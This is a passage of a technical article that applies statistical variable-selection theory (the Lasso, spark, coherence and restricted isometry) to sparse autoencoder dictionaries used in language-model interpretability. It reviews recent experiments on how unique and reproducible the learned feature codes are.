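# What statistical variable selection theory predicts about interpretability dictionaries

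## Dictionaries of activations as a variable selection problem

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can follow. One of its main tools for large language models is the learned dictionary, a long list of directions. A few of these directions, added together in the right amounts, approximately rebuild the model's internal state at a given moment. Researchers attach a meaning to each direction, such as "Arabic text", and read the few chosen ones as a description of what the model is representing.

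That reading is only as reliable as the choice of features. Picking a few explanatory variables from many candidates is an old problem in statistics called variable selection, and statisticians have proved many results about when a method picks the right ones and when no method could. The equations for dictionaries are nearly the same, so the theorems also yield predictions about dictionaries. Whether those predictions hold depends on assumptions, some of which researchers can check against measurements. The practical question is how far to trust that a feature in a dictionary is one the model uses.

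### Activations, directions and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector x of d numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many experiments, d is 768. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and these vectors form the residual stream.

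Single coordinates of x seldom have a clean meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is that certain directions do. In the version that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives, an activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions,

x ≈ c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where each v has length 1 and stands for one feature, such as sentiment or grammatical number, and each weight a is the strength of that feature on the token. A feature may be a complicated function of the text. Only the step from the feature values to the activation has to be linear, a point that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, are careful to make. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

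The hypothesis is less clear than its popularity suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether its common formulations are falsifiable, and concludes that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a specified model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. Variable selection has the same problem, because asking whether a method found the true variables assumes that true variables exist.

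A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model with 768-dimensional activations plausibly represents more than 768 features. Superposition is the proposal that the model stores more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but this does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how sparse the features were. With dense features, the network kept two and dropped three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. They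 add that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example with three directions in a plane at 120° to each other, so the inner product of any two is −½. Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength t. Projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength along these same directions, the activation is zero because the directions sum to zero. No method can then distinguish it from the activation with no active features.

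### The sparse autoencoder

Classical tools such as principal component analysis return at most d directions, too few if superposition holds. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations to find more. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, adds a bias b and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. The result is the code z, which has one number for each of the SAE's m latents, where m is usually much larger than the activation's dimension d. The decoder uses the code to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the activation. The decoder's matrix D is the dictionary, and each column is an atom, the candidate direction for one feature. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average.

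Without further restriction, an SAE with m larger than d could copy its input, which would be uninformative. Training therefore also forces most entries of z to be zero, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they do this.

The older method uses an L1 penalty. The function σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the code and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This works only if the atoms are held at length 1. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that training could otherwise shrink the code and lengthen the atoms to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. The L1 penalty also grows with the size of each active latent, not just with the number of active latents, so it pulls all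 the values towards zero, an effect called shrinkage.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly and every token gets the same number of active latents. They trained an autoencoder of this kind with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

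JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs, gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, the L0 of the code. The threshold is meant for latents whose encoder value is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but understates every true value by the same amount, whereas a threshold removes them and leaves the high values unchanged. Training θ is difficult because a tiny change in it usually has no effect on a given token and so gives no gradient. But the loss averaged over many tokens varies smoothly with θ, and its slope can be estimated from the tokens whose values fall close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma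 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity.

The researcher chooses m in all of these designs. Shi and colleagues stress that m is not a count of the model's features. One of the largest published dictionaries, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million are live.

### Sparse regression and the Lasso

The statistical problem starts from the linear regression model

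y = Xβ + ε.

Here y is a list of n observed responses, X is a table with n rows and p columns, one column for each candidate variable, β holds the p unknown coefficients and ε is noise. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) includes a standard example with 442 diabetes patients, where the candidate variables are ten baseline measurements and the response is the progress of the disease a year later. The regression is sparse if most of the true coefficients are zero. The support S is the set of variables with nonzero coefficients, and variable selection is the attempt to find it.

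The obvious method is to try every subset of k variables and keep the one that fits best, but this best-subset problem is NP-hard in general. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) put the practical limit for solving it exactly at roughly 30 candidates. Interpretability dictionaries are far larger. Gao and colleagues, for example, compared SAE designs at 32,768 atoms, and there are about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 32 atoms from a dictionary of that size.

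Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a way round. The Lasso limits the sum of the absolute coefficients or, equivalently, charges for it:

minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|).

This problem is convex, so standard algorithms solve it, and its solutions contain exact zeros. The zeros are easiest to explain when the columns of X are orthogonal and have length 1. The ordinary least squares estimate of βⱼ is then uⱼ, the inner product of column j with y. The squared error splits into separate terms, so each coefficient can be found by minimising ½(βⱼ − uⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|. For positive βⱼ, the slope is βⱼ − uⱼ + λ, which is zero at βⱼ = uⱼ − λ, and that value is positive only if uⱼ exceeds λ. By symmetry, the minimum is at a negative value, uⱼ + λ, only if uⱼ is below −λ. If uⱼ lies between −λ and λ, the minimum is at exactly zero. The solution therefore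 moves every uⱼ towards zero by λ, stopping at zero, an operation known as soft thresholding.

For four candidate variables with u = (5.2, 2.9, 0.4, −0.2) and λ = 1, the Lasso returns (4.2, 1.9, 0, 0). Best subset selection with k = 2 hard-thresholds u, keeping the two largest values unchanged to give (5.2, 2.9, 0, 0).

SAE encoders closely resemble these two operations. Suppose the atoms were orthogonal and the encoder matrix W were the transpose of D, so that it computed the inner product of each atom with the activation (ignoring the decoder bias). A ReLU encoder with bias −λ would then compute exactly the Lasso solution under the constraint that coefficients are nonnegative. A TopK encoder would perform best subset selection under the same constraint, and JumpReLU would be hard thresholding with a separate threshold for each latent. Gao and colleagues start training with the encoder set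 to the transpose of the decoder.

But m atoms in d dimensions cannot all be orthogonal when m exceeds d. Once atoms overlap, the inner product of an atom with the activation includes contributions from the other active atoms, and one pass through an encoder no longer solves the Lasso in general. An SAE works on the sparse coding problem under the constraint that one fixed formula must produce the code, a description that *Priors in Time* (2025) adopts. One argument for accepting this constraint is that a language model can read its own features only with operations that take little compute, so it may also be unable to use a code that takes a long iterative search to find. Shi and colleagues trace this argument through the SAE literature and note that its proponents did not test it.

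### One token as one regression

Put side by side, the vocabularies match line by line:

| Sparse regression | Dictionary of activations |
|---|---|
| responses y | activation x of one token |
| number of observations, n | number of dimensions, d |
| table of variables, X | dictionary D |
| number of candidate variables, p | number of atoms, m |
| coefficients β | code z |
| support S | set of active latents |
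| number of nonzero coefficients, k | L0 of the code |
| noise ε | residual, the part of x that the dictionary fails to rebuild |

Each token is a separate regression, with a new y and the same X. For GPT-2 small and 32,768 atoms, each regression has 768 observations and 32,768 candidate variables. The correspondence is mathematical. Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* treats subset selection in regression, sparse approximation and signal denoising as one problem, finding which entries of an unknown vector are nonzero.

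Some of the lines leave out real differences, however. A statistician who lacks data can often collect more, and many classical theorems describe what happens as n grows. In the regression for a single token, n is the width of the model. More text adds regressions but doesn't add rows to any of them, so a theorem about large n becomes a statement about wide models.

The noise also differs from the textbook case, where it is random and independent of everything else. The residual of an SAE may contain features that the dictionary missed. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to reconstruction error as their SAEs grew, and the fits improved substantially when they included a term for error that remains however large the SAE gets. They suggest that this error could come from unstructured noise in the activations or from other kinds of structure. The classical theorems apply much better to unstructured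 noise.

Statisticians usually know X in advance. Researchers in signal processing also used fixed dictionaries for a long time, until Olshausen and Field learned one from patches of natural images in 1996. According to Mairal and colleagues, learning a dictionary is feasible because the signals come from a common source, whereas the regression problems in a statistics journal are generally unrelated. Activations from one layer of one model also share a source, and an SAE relies on this to learn its dictionary.

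### Selecting a code, a dictionary or an explanation

With D unknown, "selection" can refer to different tasks, and results about one of them often circulate as if they were about another.

In coding, the dictionary is given and the task is to find which atoms make up one activation. The table applies unchanged, and most of the classical theory covers this case.

Dictionary learning estimates both the atoms and a code for each token from many activations. Because X is not known, selection can fail in a new way when the learned dictionary has no atom for some feature, or has one atom for a blend of two features. Even a perfect coding method then cannot select the right variable.

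The last step in practice is explanation, where a researcher wants to know which latents of a trained SAE account for a concept or behaviour. For example, Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent for each task, and kept the latent that did best. This is variable selection again, but now the observations are labelled examples, the candidate variables are the m latents, and the response is the label. More data does help here, but with so many candidates, some unrelated latents will look significant by chance. Hesterberg and colleagues calculate that the best of ten variables unrelated to the response passes a 5% significance test about 40% of the time. Testing 32,768 unrelated latents one by one at the same level would produce about 1,600 passes.

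Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are useful mainly for explanation, at least when nobody can name the concept beforehand. In large evaluations, simple baselines detect known concepts better than SAEs do, while SAEs have succeeded on open questions, such as which concepts predict how many readers engage with a news headline. If they are right, selection errors matter more, because the chosen latent is itself the finding and no concept was fixed in advance to check it against.

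### Predicting, estimating and selecting

Even a single regression can be judged by several criteria. Omidiran and Wainwright (2008), in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise*, distinguish the error in the predictions Xβ, the error in the coefficients β, and whether the method recovers the support S. For a dictionary, these correspond to whether the code reconstructs the activation, whether the code's values are right, and whether the right latents are active.

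Prediction and support recovery, two of these goals, can conflict in the four-variable example above. Suppose the true coefficients are (5, 3, 0, 0), with noise accounting for the observed u = (5.2, 2.9, 0.4, −0.2). The Lasso predicts best at λ = 0.175, with a squared error of about 0.13, but all four coefficients are then nonzero. Getting the support right requires λ to be at least 0.4, which raises the error to at least 0.29. Tuning the penalty for prediction therefore selects two irrelevant variables. Hesterberg and colleagues describe the same pattern for sparse models with many irrelevant variables, where the penalty that predicts best tends to let some of them in with small coefficients.

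In that example the prediction error and the coefficient error are equal because the columns are orthogonal. When columns overlap, the two errors differ. Two of the blood measurements in the diabetes data have a correlation of 0.90, and their coefficients grow quickly in opposite directions as the Lasso penalty decreases. The two contributions largely cancel, so the predictions barely change, but anyone who reads the coefficients as effects of the two measurements will be badly misled.

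Prediction, coefficient estimation and support recovery also require different assumptions. Tibshirani and Wasserman's lecture notes, *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, bound the Lasso's prediction error with almost no conditions on X. To bound the error in the coefficients, they require, roughly, that no sparse combination of columns nearly cancels out, a condition they consider unlikely to hold in any real problem and impossible to check. To recover the support, they also require that the active variables not approximate any inactive one too closely, and that every true nonzero coefficient exceed a certain size. They call these last assumptions "even stronger (and less believable)". A guarantee for prediction therefore need not carry over to the coefficients or the support. SAE training optimises reconstruction, which is prediction, but interpretability researchers mostly want to make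 claims about the support.

Even a correct support doesn't establish that the network uses the selected directions. Shi and colleagues separate the claim that a method has identified a direction from the claim that the network uses it. Testing the second claim requires changing the feature inside the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies. Selection theory covers only identification, though identification matters for these experiments because an experiment on the wrong direction is hard to interpret.

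## Coherence, restricted isometry and the uniqueness of a sparse code

Selection can fail even with exactly the right dictionary, in which every feature has its own atom and every activation is a sum of k atoms with zero residual. Another set of k atoms may add up to the same activation, and then the set the model used cannot be determined from the activation alone. Whether this happens depends on the geometry of the dictionary, and the classical results give conditions that rule it out.

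### Spark and coherence

Suppose two different codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation. Then Dz = Dz′, so the difference u = z − z′ satisfies Du = 0 and has at most 2k nonzero entries, which means some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. Conversely, if such a set exists, some weighted sum of its atoms equals zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of that equation gives two different k-sparse codes for one activation. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, so every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k.

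The three directions at 120° from the superposition example have a spark of 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three sum to zero. A code with one active feature is therefore unique, but a code with two may not be, since v₁ + v₂ is the same vector as −v₃. Most SAEs produce only nonnegative codes, which would rule out −v₃, so the spark condition is somewhat stricter than necessary for them.

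The spark is at most d + 1, and atoms with random directions reach that maximum with probability 1. At d = 4,096, codes with up to 2,048 active latents would then be unique. This guarantee is of limited use because the spark reflects only exact linear dependence. Two atoms a tenth of a degree apart are linearly independent, even though the slightest residual makes them interchangeable. Computing the spark of a given dictionary is also intractable in general.

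Coherence is easier to compute and takes near-dependence into account. It is the largest absolute inner product μ between two different atoms. To connect it to the spark, take a nonzero u with Du = 0 and r nonzero entries, and let uⱼ be the largest of them in absolute value. The inner product of Du with atom j is uⱼ plus r − 1 other terms, each at most μ|uⱼ| in size. The total is zero, so |uⱼ| ≤ (r − 1)μ|uⱼ|, which means that r is at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and every k-sparse code is unique if

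k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Donoho and Elad proved this in 2003. Tropp showed in 2004 that two practical methods find the code under the same inequality. One is L1 minimisation, the noise-free relative of the Lasso. The other is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which repeatedly adds the atom that best matches what is left of the activation and then refits the coefficients.

The guarantee is only useful if μ can be small, and Welch found a lower limit in 1974. Write all the inner products between atoms in an m × m table, G = DᵀD. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues of G sum to m, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when d eigenvalues equal m/d, and is then m²/d. But the sum of squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries of G, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Rearranging gives

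μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, the bound is exactly ½, so the 120° arrangement is the best possible.

For a dictionary of realistic size, with d = 4,096 and m = 131,072, the Welch bound is about 0.0154, and (1 + 1/0.0154)/2 is just over 33. Even if a dictionary reached this bound, its coherence would guarantee a unique sparse code only up to 33 active latents, which is towards the lower end of the range that researchers commonly use. With random directions, the largest of the 8.6 billion inner products would be about 0.10, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 5.

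### Coherence in trained dictionaries

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of exactly this size on the middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They compared a TopK SAE with one based on the adaptive elastic net, a variant of the Lasso for correlated variables. At 32, 64 and 128 active latents, the TopK dictionaries had a maximum coherence of 1.000, so each contained at least one pair of nearly identical atoms. The adaptive elastic net dictionaries had maxima of 0.585, 0.862 and 0.989 at similar sparsities.

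All of these values certify k = 1 at most, as does any coherence of ⅓ or more, since at ⅓ k must be less than (1 + 3)/2 = 2. On Pythia-70M, a small open research model, dictionaries of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions could in principle certify k = 12. Chaudhry and colleagues measured maximum coherences between 0.94 and 0.99, which again certify only one active latent.

The Llama result may partly reflect the training, because the TopK baseline had none of the usual mechanisms for reviving dead latents, and 80% to 88% of its latents were dead. But dead latents can't fully explain the near-copies, because the Pythia TopK dictionary with 16 active latents had a maximum coherence of 0.986 with only 2.3% of its latents dead.

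A maximum also describes only the worst pair. For typical values, the paper reports a median and a 90th percentile. It defines an atom's nearest-neighbour coherence as its largest absolute inner product with any other atom, and the two figures are most likely percentiles of this quantity over atoms, although the paper does not say so outright. The reported medians, between 0.087 and 0.127, fit that reading. With random directions at the Llama scale, an atom's nearest neighbour would have an inner product of about 0.07, whereas the median over all pairs would be about 0.01.

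Even so, the TopK medians are probably uninformative about the latents in use, because most atoms belong to dead latents. The 90th percentiles are more informative, and range from 0.31 to 0.44. About 13,000 atoms therefore have a neighbour at least that close, and the dictionaries had only 16,000 to 26,000 live latents. If the crowded atoms are mostly live, at least half of the live latents have a close neighbour.

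The adaptive elastic net lowered the 90th percentile on Llama to between 0.14 and 0.22, but roughly doubled it on Pythia, from about 0.33 to between 0.63 and 0.69. Chaudhry and colleagues mark the lower value as better for Llama and the higher value as better for Pythia, although a lower value is better for recovering codes in both.

### Restricted isometry

Coherence compares atoms two at a time, whereas the restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns all the atoms of a support together. A dictionary has this property at sparsity s, with constant δ, if

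(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero entries. The smallest δ that works is δₛ. Equivalently, for any s atoms, the eigenvalues of their table of inner products all lie between 1 − δₛ and 1 + δₛ.

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse code can produce a zero activation, so k-sparse codes are unique. δ₂ₖ also gives a bound for the noisy case, which the spark does not. If two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). Candès proved in 2008 that if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, about 0.414, then without noise L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code exactly. With noise, its error is at most a constant times the size of the noise.

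The Gram matrix of two atoms with inner product a has eigenvalues 1 + a and 1 − a, so δ₂ equals μ. Since δₛ can't decrease as s grows, a coherence above 0.414 violates Candès's condition at every k, even k = 1. The maximum coherences of the Llama and Pythia dictionaries are all above 0.414, so their worst pairs alone rule out a recovery guarantee from this RIP condition.

RIP is appealing because random matrices satisfy it in relatively few dimensions. Suppose the entries of D are independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that atoms have length about 1. For one fixed code z, ‖Dz‖² is an average of d independent contributions, and the probability that it differs from ‖z‖² by more than a fraction δ falls roughly as exp(−cδ²d) for some constant c. A finite grid of codes, with size exponential in s, is enough to cover all codes on one support of s atoms, and there are at most (em/s)ˢ supports.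 The failure probabilities, summed over all grid points and supports, have a small total once d exceeds a constant times s·log(m/s). The required dimension therefore grows almost in proportion to the sparsity, whereas the coherence guarantee only reaches k of order √d when m is much larger than d.

That advantage is in growth rates, and the constants reverse it at d = 4,096 and m = 131,072. At that size, the standard tail bound for Gaussian matrices, combined with this counting argument, guarantees δ₂ₖ < 0.414 only up to k = 2, while the simpler coherence bound allows k up to 5 for a random dictionary of the same size.

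A trained dictionary isn't random, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to check the dictionary itself. For k = 32, this means examining about 10²³⁸ supports of 64 atoms. A general shortcut is unlikely to exist because, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) points out, certifying RIP is NP-hard. Refuting RIP can be easy, though, because one near-duplicate pair of atoms is enough.

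A token's sparse code may be unique even when the certificate fails, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they cover every support, including combinations of atoms that no text would ever activate together. A pair of near-copies among 131,072 atoms makes the choice between those two atoms unreliable, but the code for a token that involves neither may still be unique and easy to find. If an SAE with a failed certificate reconstructs activations well, that does not show that its codes are unique, because different supports may reconstruct the activations equally well.

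### Checking only the supports that occur

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) addresses this problem by restricting RIP to supports that occur in the data. A dictionary satisfies this approximate RIP if, for any two independently drawn tokens, the inequality above holds for all codes on the union of the two tokens' supports. This condition is weaker than classical RIP, and its guarantees apply only to activations from the same distribution.

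The restriction also makes the condition roughly measurable. For a set S of atoms with length 1, the average squared deviation of the eigenvalues from 1 equals the sum of all squared inner products between different atoms in S, divided by the size of S. Nelson and colleagues compute this average for the 2k latents with the largest encoder values on a token, as a stand-in for two supports that interact strongly, and add it to the training loss as a penalty. At their settings of k = 40 and d = 768, random atoms would score about 79/768, or 0.10. But the score is an average, and the theorem below depends on the largest deviation, which is about 0.75 for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions.

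They define identifiability as agreement between training runs, meaning that two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data should have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. This is a weaker requirement than finding the model's own features, since two runs could agree on the wrong answer, but if they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

Their first theorem is that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. The construction uses a dictionary with two different pairs of atoms in the same plane, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is 3 times each atom in the first pair added together, but also √5 times each atom in the second pair added together. Both codes are nonnegative, have two active latents and reconstruct the activation perfectly. Any encoder for such a dictionary has an alternative that reconstructs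 at least as accurately and activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore produce identical atoms but different explanations of the same token. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs learn them. The construction is also extreme, because all m atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions.

The second theorem gives conditions under which both the atoms and the codes nearly agree. Both SAEs must meet these conditions:

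- The approximate RIP holds with δ below 1.
- For each latent, two supports occur that have only this latent in common, and any two latents also occur in separate, non-overlapping supports.
- The reconstruction error is below a fixed threshold on every token.
- On each support that occurs, the code values vary enough to fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions.
- The activations are bounded, and the code is the least squares solution on its support.

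The proof compares the k-dimensional subspaces that the supports span. If k sufficiently varied activations share a support in the first SAE and also share one in the second, the two subspaces must be nearly the same when error is low. If two supports have just one latent in common, their subspaces meet in a single line along that latent's atom. The matching subspaces in the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, which identifies the atom up to sign. Agreement between the codes follows from RIP. The remaining disagreement is proportional to the reconstruction error.

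After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and found that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak. The varied activations must share a support in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed this in only one, so they strengthened it. The computer check covers the matching of atoms and the error bounds, but not the proof that the new assumption yields a suitable batch of activations. The check also showed that two of the conditions, least squares codes and non-overlapping supports, are unnecessary.

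Two of the remaining conditions look doubtful for language models. If one latent is active only when another is, as might happen with a specific concept and a broader one, then any two supports that both contain the first also both contain the second. The error threshold is a more serious obstacle. Even in the most favourable case, with perfectly orthogonal atoms and k = 40, it is at most about 0.7% of the activation's length. The TopK SAE in their Pythia experiment had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1, so its typical error was about 41% of the activation's length. The theorem explains what could make codes stable, but it does not guarantee stability for any of the SAEs they trained on real activations.

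### What happened when they trained the SAEs

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs. The first used TopK. The second replaced it with AbsTopK, which keeps the k values largest in absolute size and so allows negative codes. The third added the isometry penalty, and the fourth also added an encoder that refines its code over five steps. All dictionaries had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions.

Two of the datasets were synthetic, with no noise and known atoms. In one, the atoms had random directions, and in the other they were clustered. The real activations came from layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, a vision model. They matched the atoms between pairs of SAEs trained from different random starts and compared the supports on the same inputs. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They also discarded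 the encoders and ran OMP on the learned dictionaries. OMP, which they call an oracle, is a greedy method and can miss the best code.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Deviation from isometry | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, OMP | Atom similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
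| | + isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| | + multi-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic, clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| | + isometry penalty | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| | + multi-step encoder | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
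| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| | + isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| | + multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| | + isometry penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| | + multi-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

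The synthetic results with random atoms fit the theory well. AbsTopK learned nearly the same atoms in each run, and OMP could use them to find nearly the same codes, with an overlap of 0.914. The SAE's own encoder reached an overlap of only 0.487 with the same dictionary, so the encoder was the weak point. The multi-step version removed this weakness. Its typical error of about 3% is above the theorem's threshold, yet the runs agreed almost perfectly, which illustrates how conservative such thresholds are. TopK did poorly here partly because the synthetic codes contain negative values, which it cannot represent.

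With clustered atoms, the isometry penalty improved the overlap for both the encoder and OMP. But the multi-step encoder was by far the most stable design, and its dictionary had the largest deviation from isometry, 0.230. This is probably because the true atoms are coherent, so a dictionary that recovers them must be coherent too. If a language model's features are also coherent, a penalty that pushes atoms apart could make codes more reproducible but less accurate.

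On Pythia, the penalty reduced the deviation from isometry from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random atoms. OMP's overlap rose from 0.398 to 0.472, but the SAE encoder's overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526. With 40 active latents, the encoder's shared latents fell from about 31 to about 28. On DINOv2, both overlaps improved, though OMP's improved only slightly. A better-conditioned dictionary makes sparse coding easier, but an SAE benefits only if its encoder can exploit the improvement, which the Pythia SAE's encoder failed to do.

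On real activations, unlike on the synthetic data, OMP codes agreed less between runs than encoder codes did in all eight comparisons. If the codes were stable because each activation had only one good sparse code, a competent solver's codes should be at least as stable as a one-pass encoder's. Part of the encoders' agreement may instead arise because both runs learned similar formulas for choosing among several acceptable codes.

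The multi-step encoder, which did very well on synthetic data, had the lowest reconstruction error on both real datasets but also the least stable atoms and codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties. A researcher who chose among the four designs by reconstruction error would have picked the least reproducible one. A standard test of how well single latents detect known concepts would not have helped, since all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on Pythia.

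### Building low coherence in

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) changed the geometry directly by making the atoms of an existing SAE more nearly orthogonal, then adapted the language model to fit them. They started from a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. They fine-tuned the SAE with a penalty on squared inner products between atoms, estimated at each step from 1,024 randomly chosen atoms. Then they froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through 20 active latents, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical word problems.

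Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, did not change significantly with the strength of the penalty. To see whether the features interfered less with one another, Miller and colleagues replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another while the model solved problems. Across 3,960 combinations of names and problems, the new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. Two broader measures of side effects improved slightly at the strongest setting, but the results for weaker penalties were mixed, and several were worse than with no penalty.

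For a dictionary of this size, the Welch bound allows a certificate up to k = 24, so one for 20 active latents is possible in principle. It would require a maximum coherence below 1/39, but the penalty acts on the sum of squares rather than the maximum. One pair of identical atoms adds only 1 to a sum that is at least about 900,000, so separating them barely lowers the penalty.

The experiment needed a moderate amount of compute, about 24 hours on four large GPUs. It shows that a model can learn to work with nearly orthogonal features on one kind of task. Its greater limitation is that it gives no evidence that the original Gemma model had such features, so the method is better suited to making a model more controllable than to understanding an existing one.

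In Mendoza-Smith's expander SAE, each atom has nonzero values in only r of the d coordinates, at random positions fixed before training. The name comes from expander graphs, in which any small group of nodes has many distinct neighbours. Similarly, any small set of atoms in an expander SAE covers close to the maximum possible number of different coordinates. Suppose every set of up to 2k atoms covers at least a fraction 1 − η of that maximum. Let β be √r times the largest entry of any atom, so that β = 1 if every atom spreads its weight evenly. Mendoza-Smith proves that, without noise, k-sparse codes are unique if 2β²η < 1, for the familiar reason that no nonzero combination of 2k atoms can then cancel.

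None of the trained dictionaries met this condition, and for some, counting nonzero entries shows that they could not. On Pythia-70M, with 512 coordinates, k = 64 and r = 50, a set of 128 atoms has 6,400 nonzero entries but can cover at most 512 coordinates. So η is at least 0.92, and 2β²η exceeds 1 however evenly the atoms spread their weight. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design and stresses that not meeting the condition does not imply failure.

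The constraint reduces both storage and accuracy. With r = 7, the Pythia dictionary had 73 times fewer learned values than an ordinary one, and its relative reconstruction error rose from 0.34 to 0.54. Zeroing the activation lowers a language model's predictive performance, and Mendoza-Smith measured how much of that loss was recovered by using the reconstruction instead. The constraint lowered the share recovered from 95% to 82% on Pythia and from 96% to 61% on layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B. Two language models rated the latents' coherence of meaning from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 2.8 for r = 7 and 3.6 for the ordinary SAE. At r = 200, the ratings were about the same as for the ordinary SAE, but the storage saving was only 2.6-fold.

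An atom with seven nonzero coordinates can point in only a small fraction of the possible directions, and single coordinates of the residual stream seldom have a clear meaning. So even if an expander dictionary met the uniqueness condition, its codes could describe directions that the model does not use.

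## How sparse and how strong features must be to be recovered

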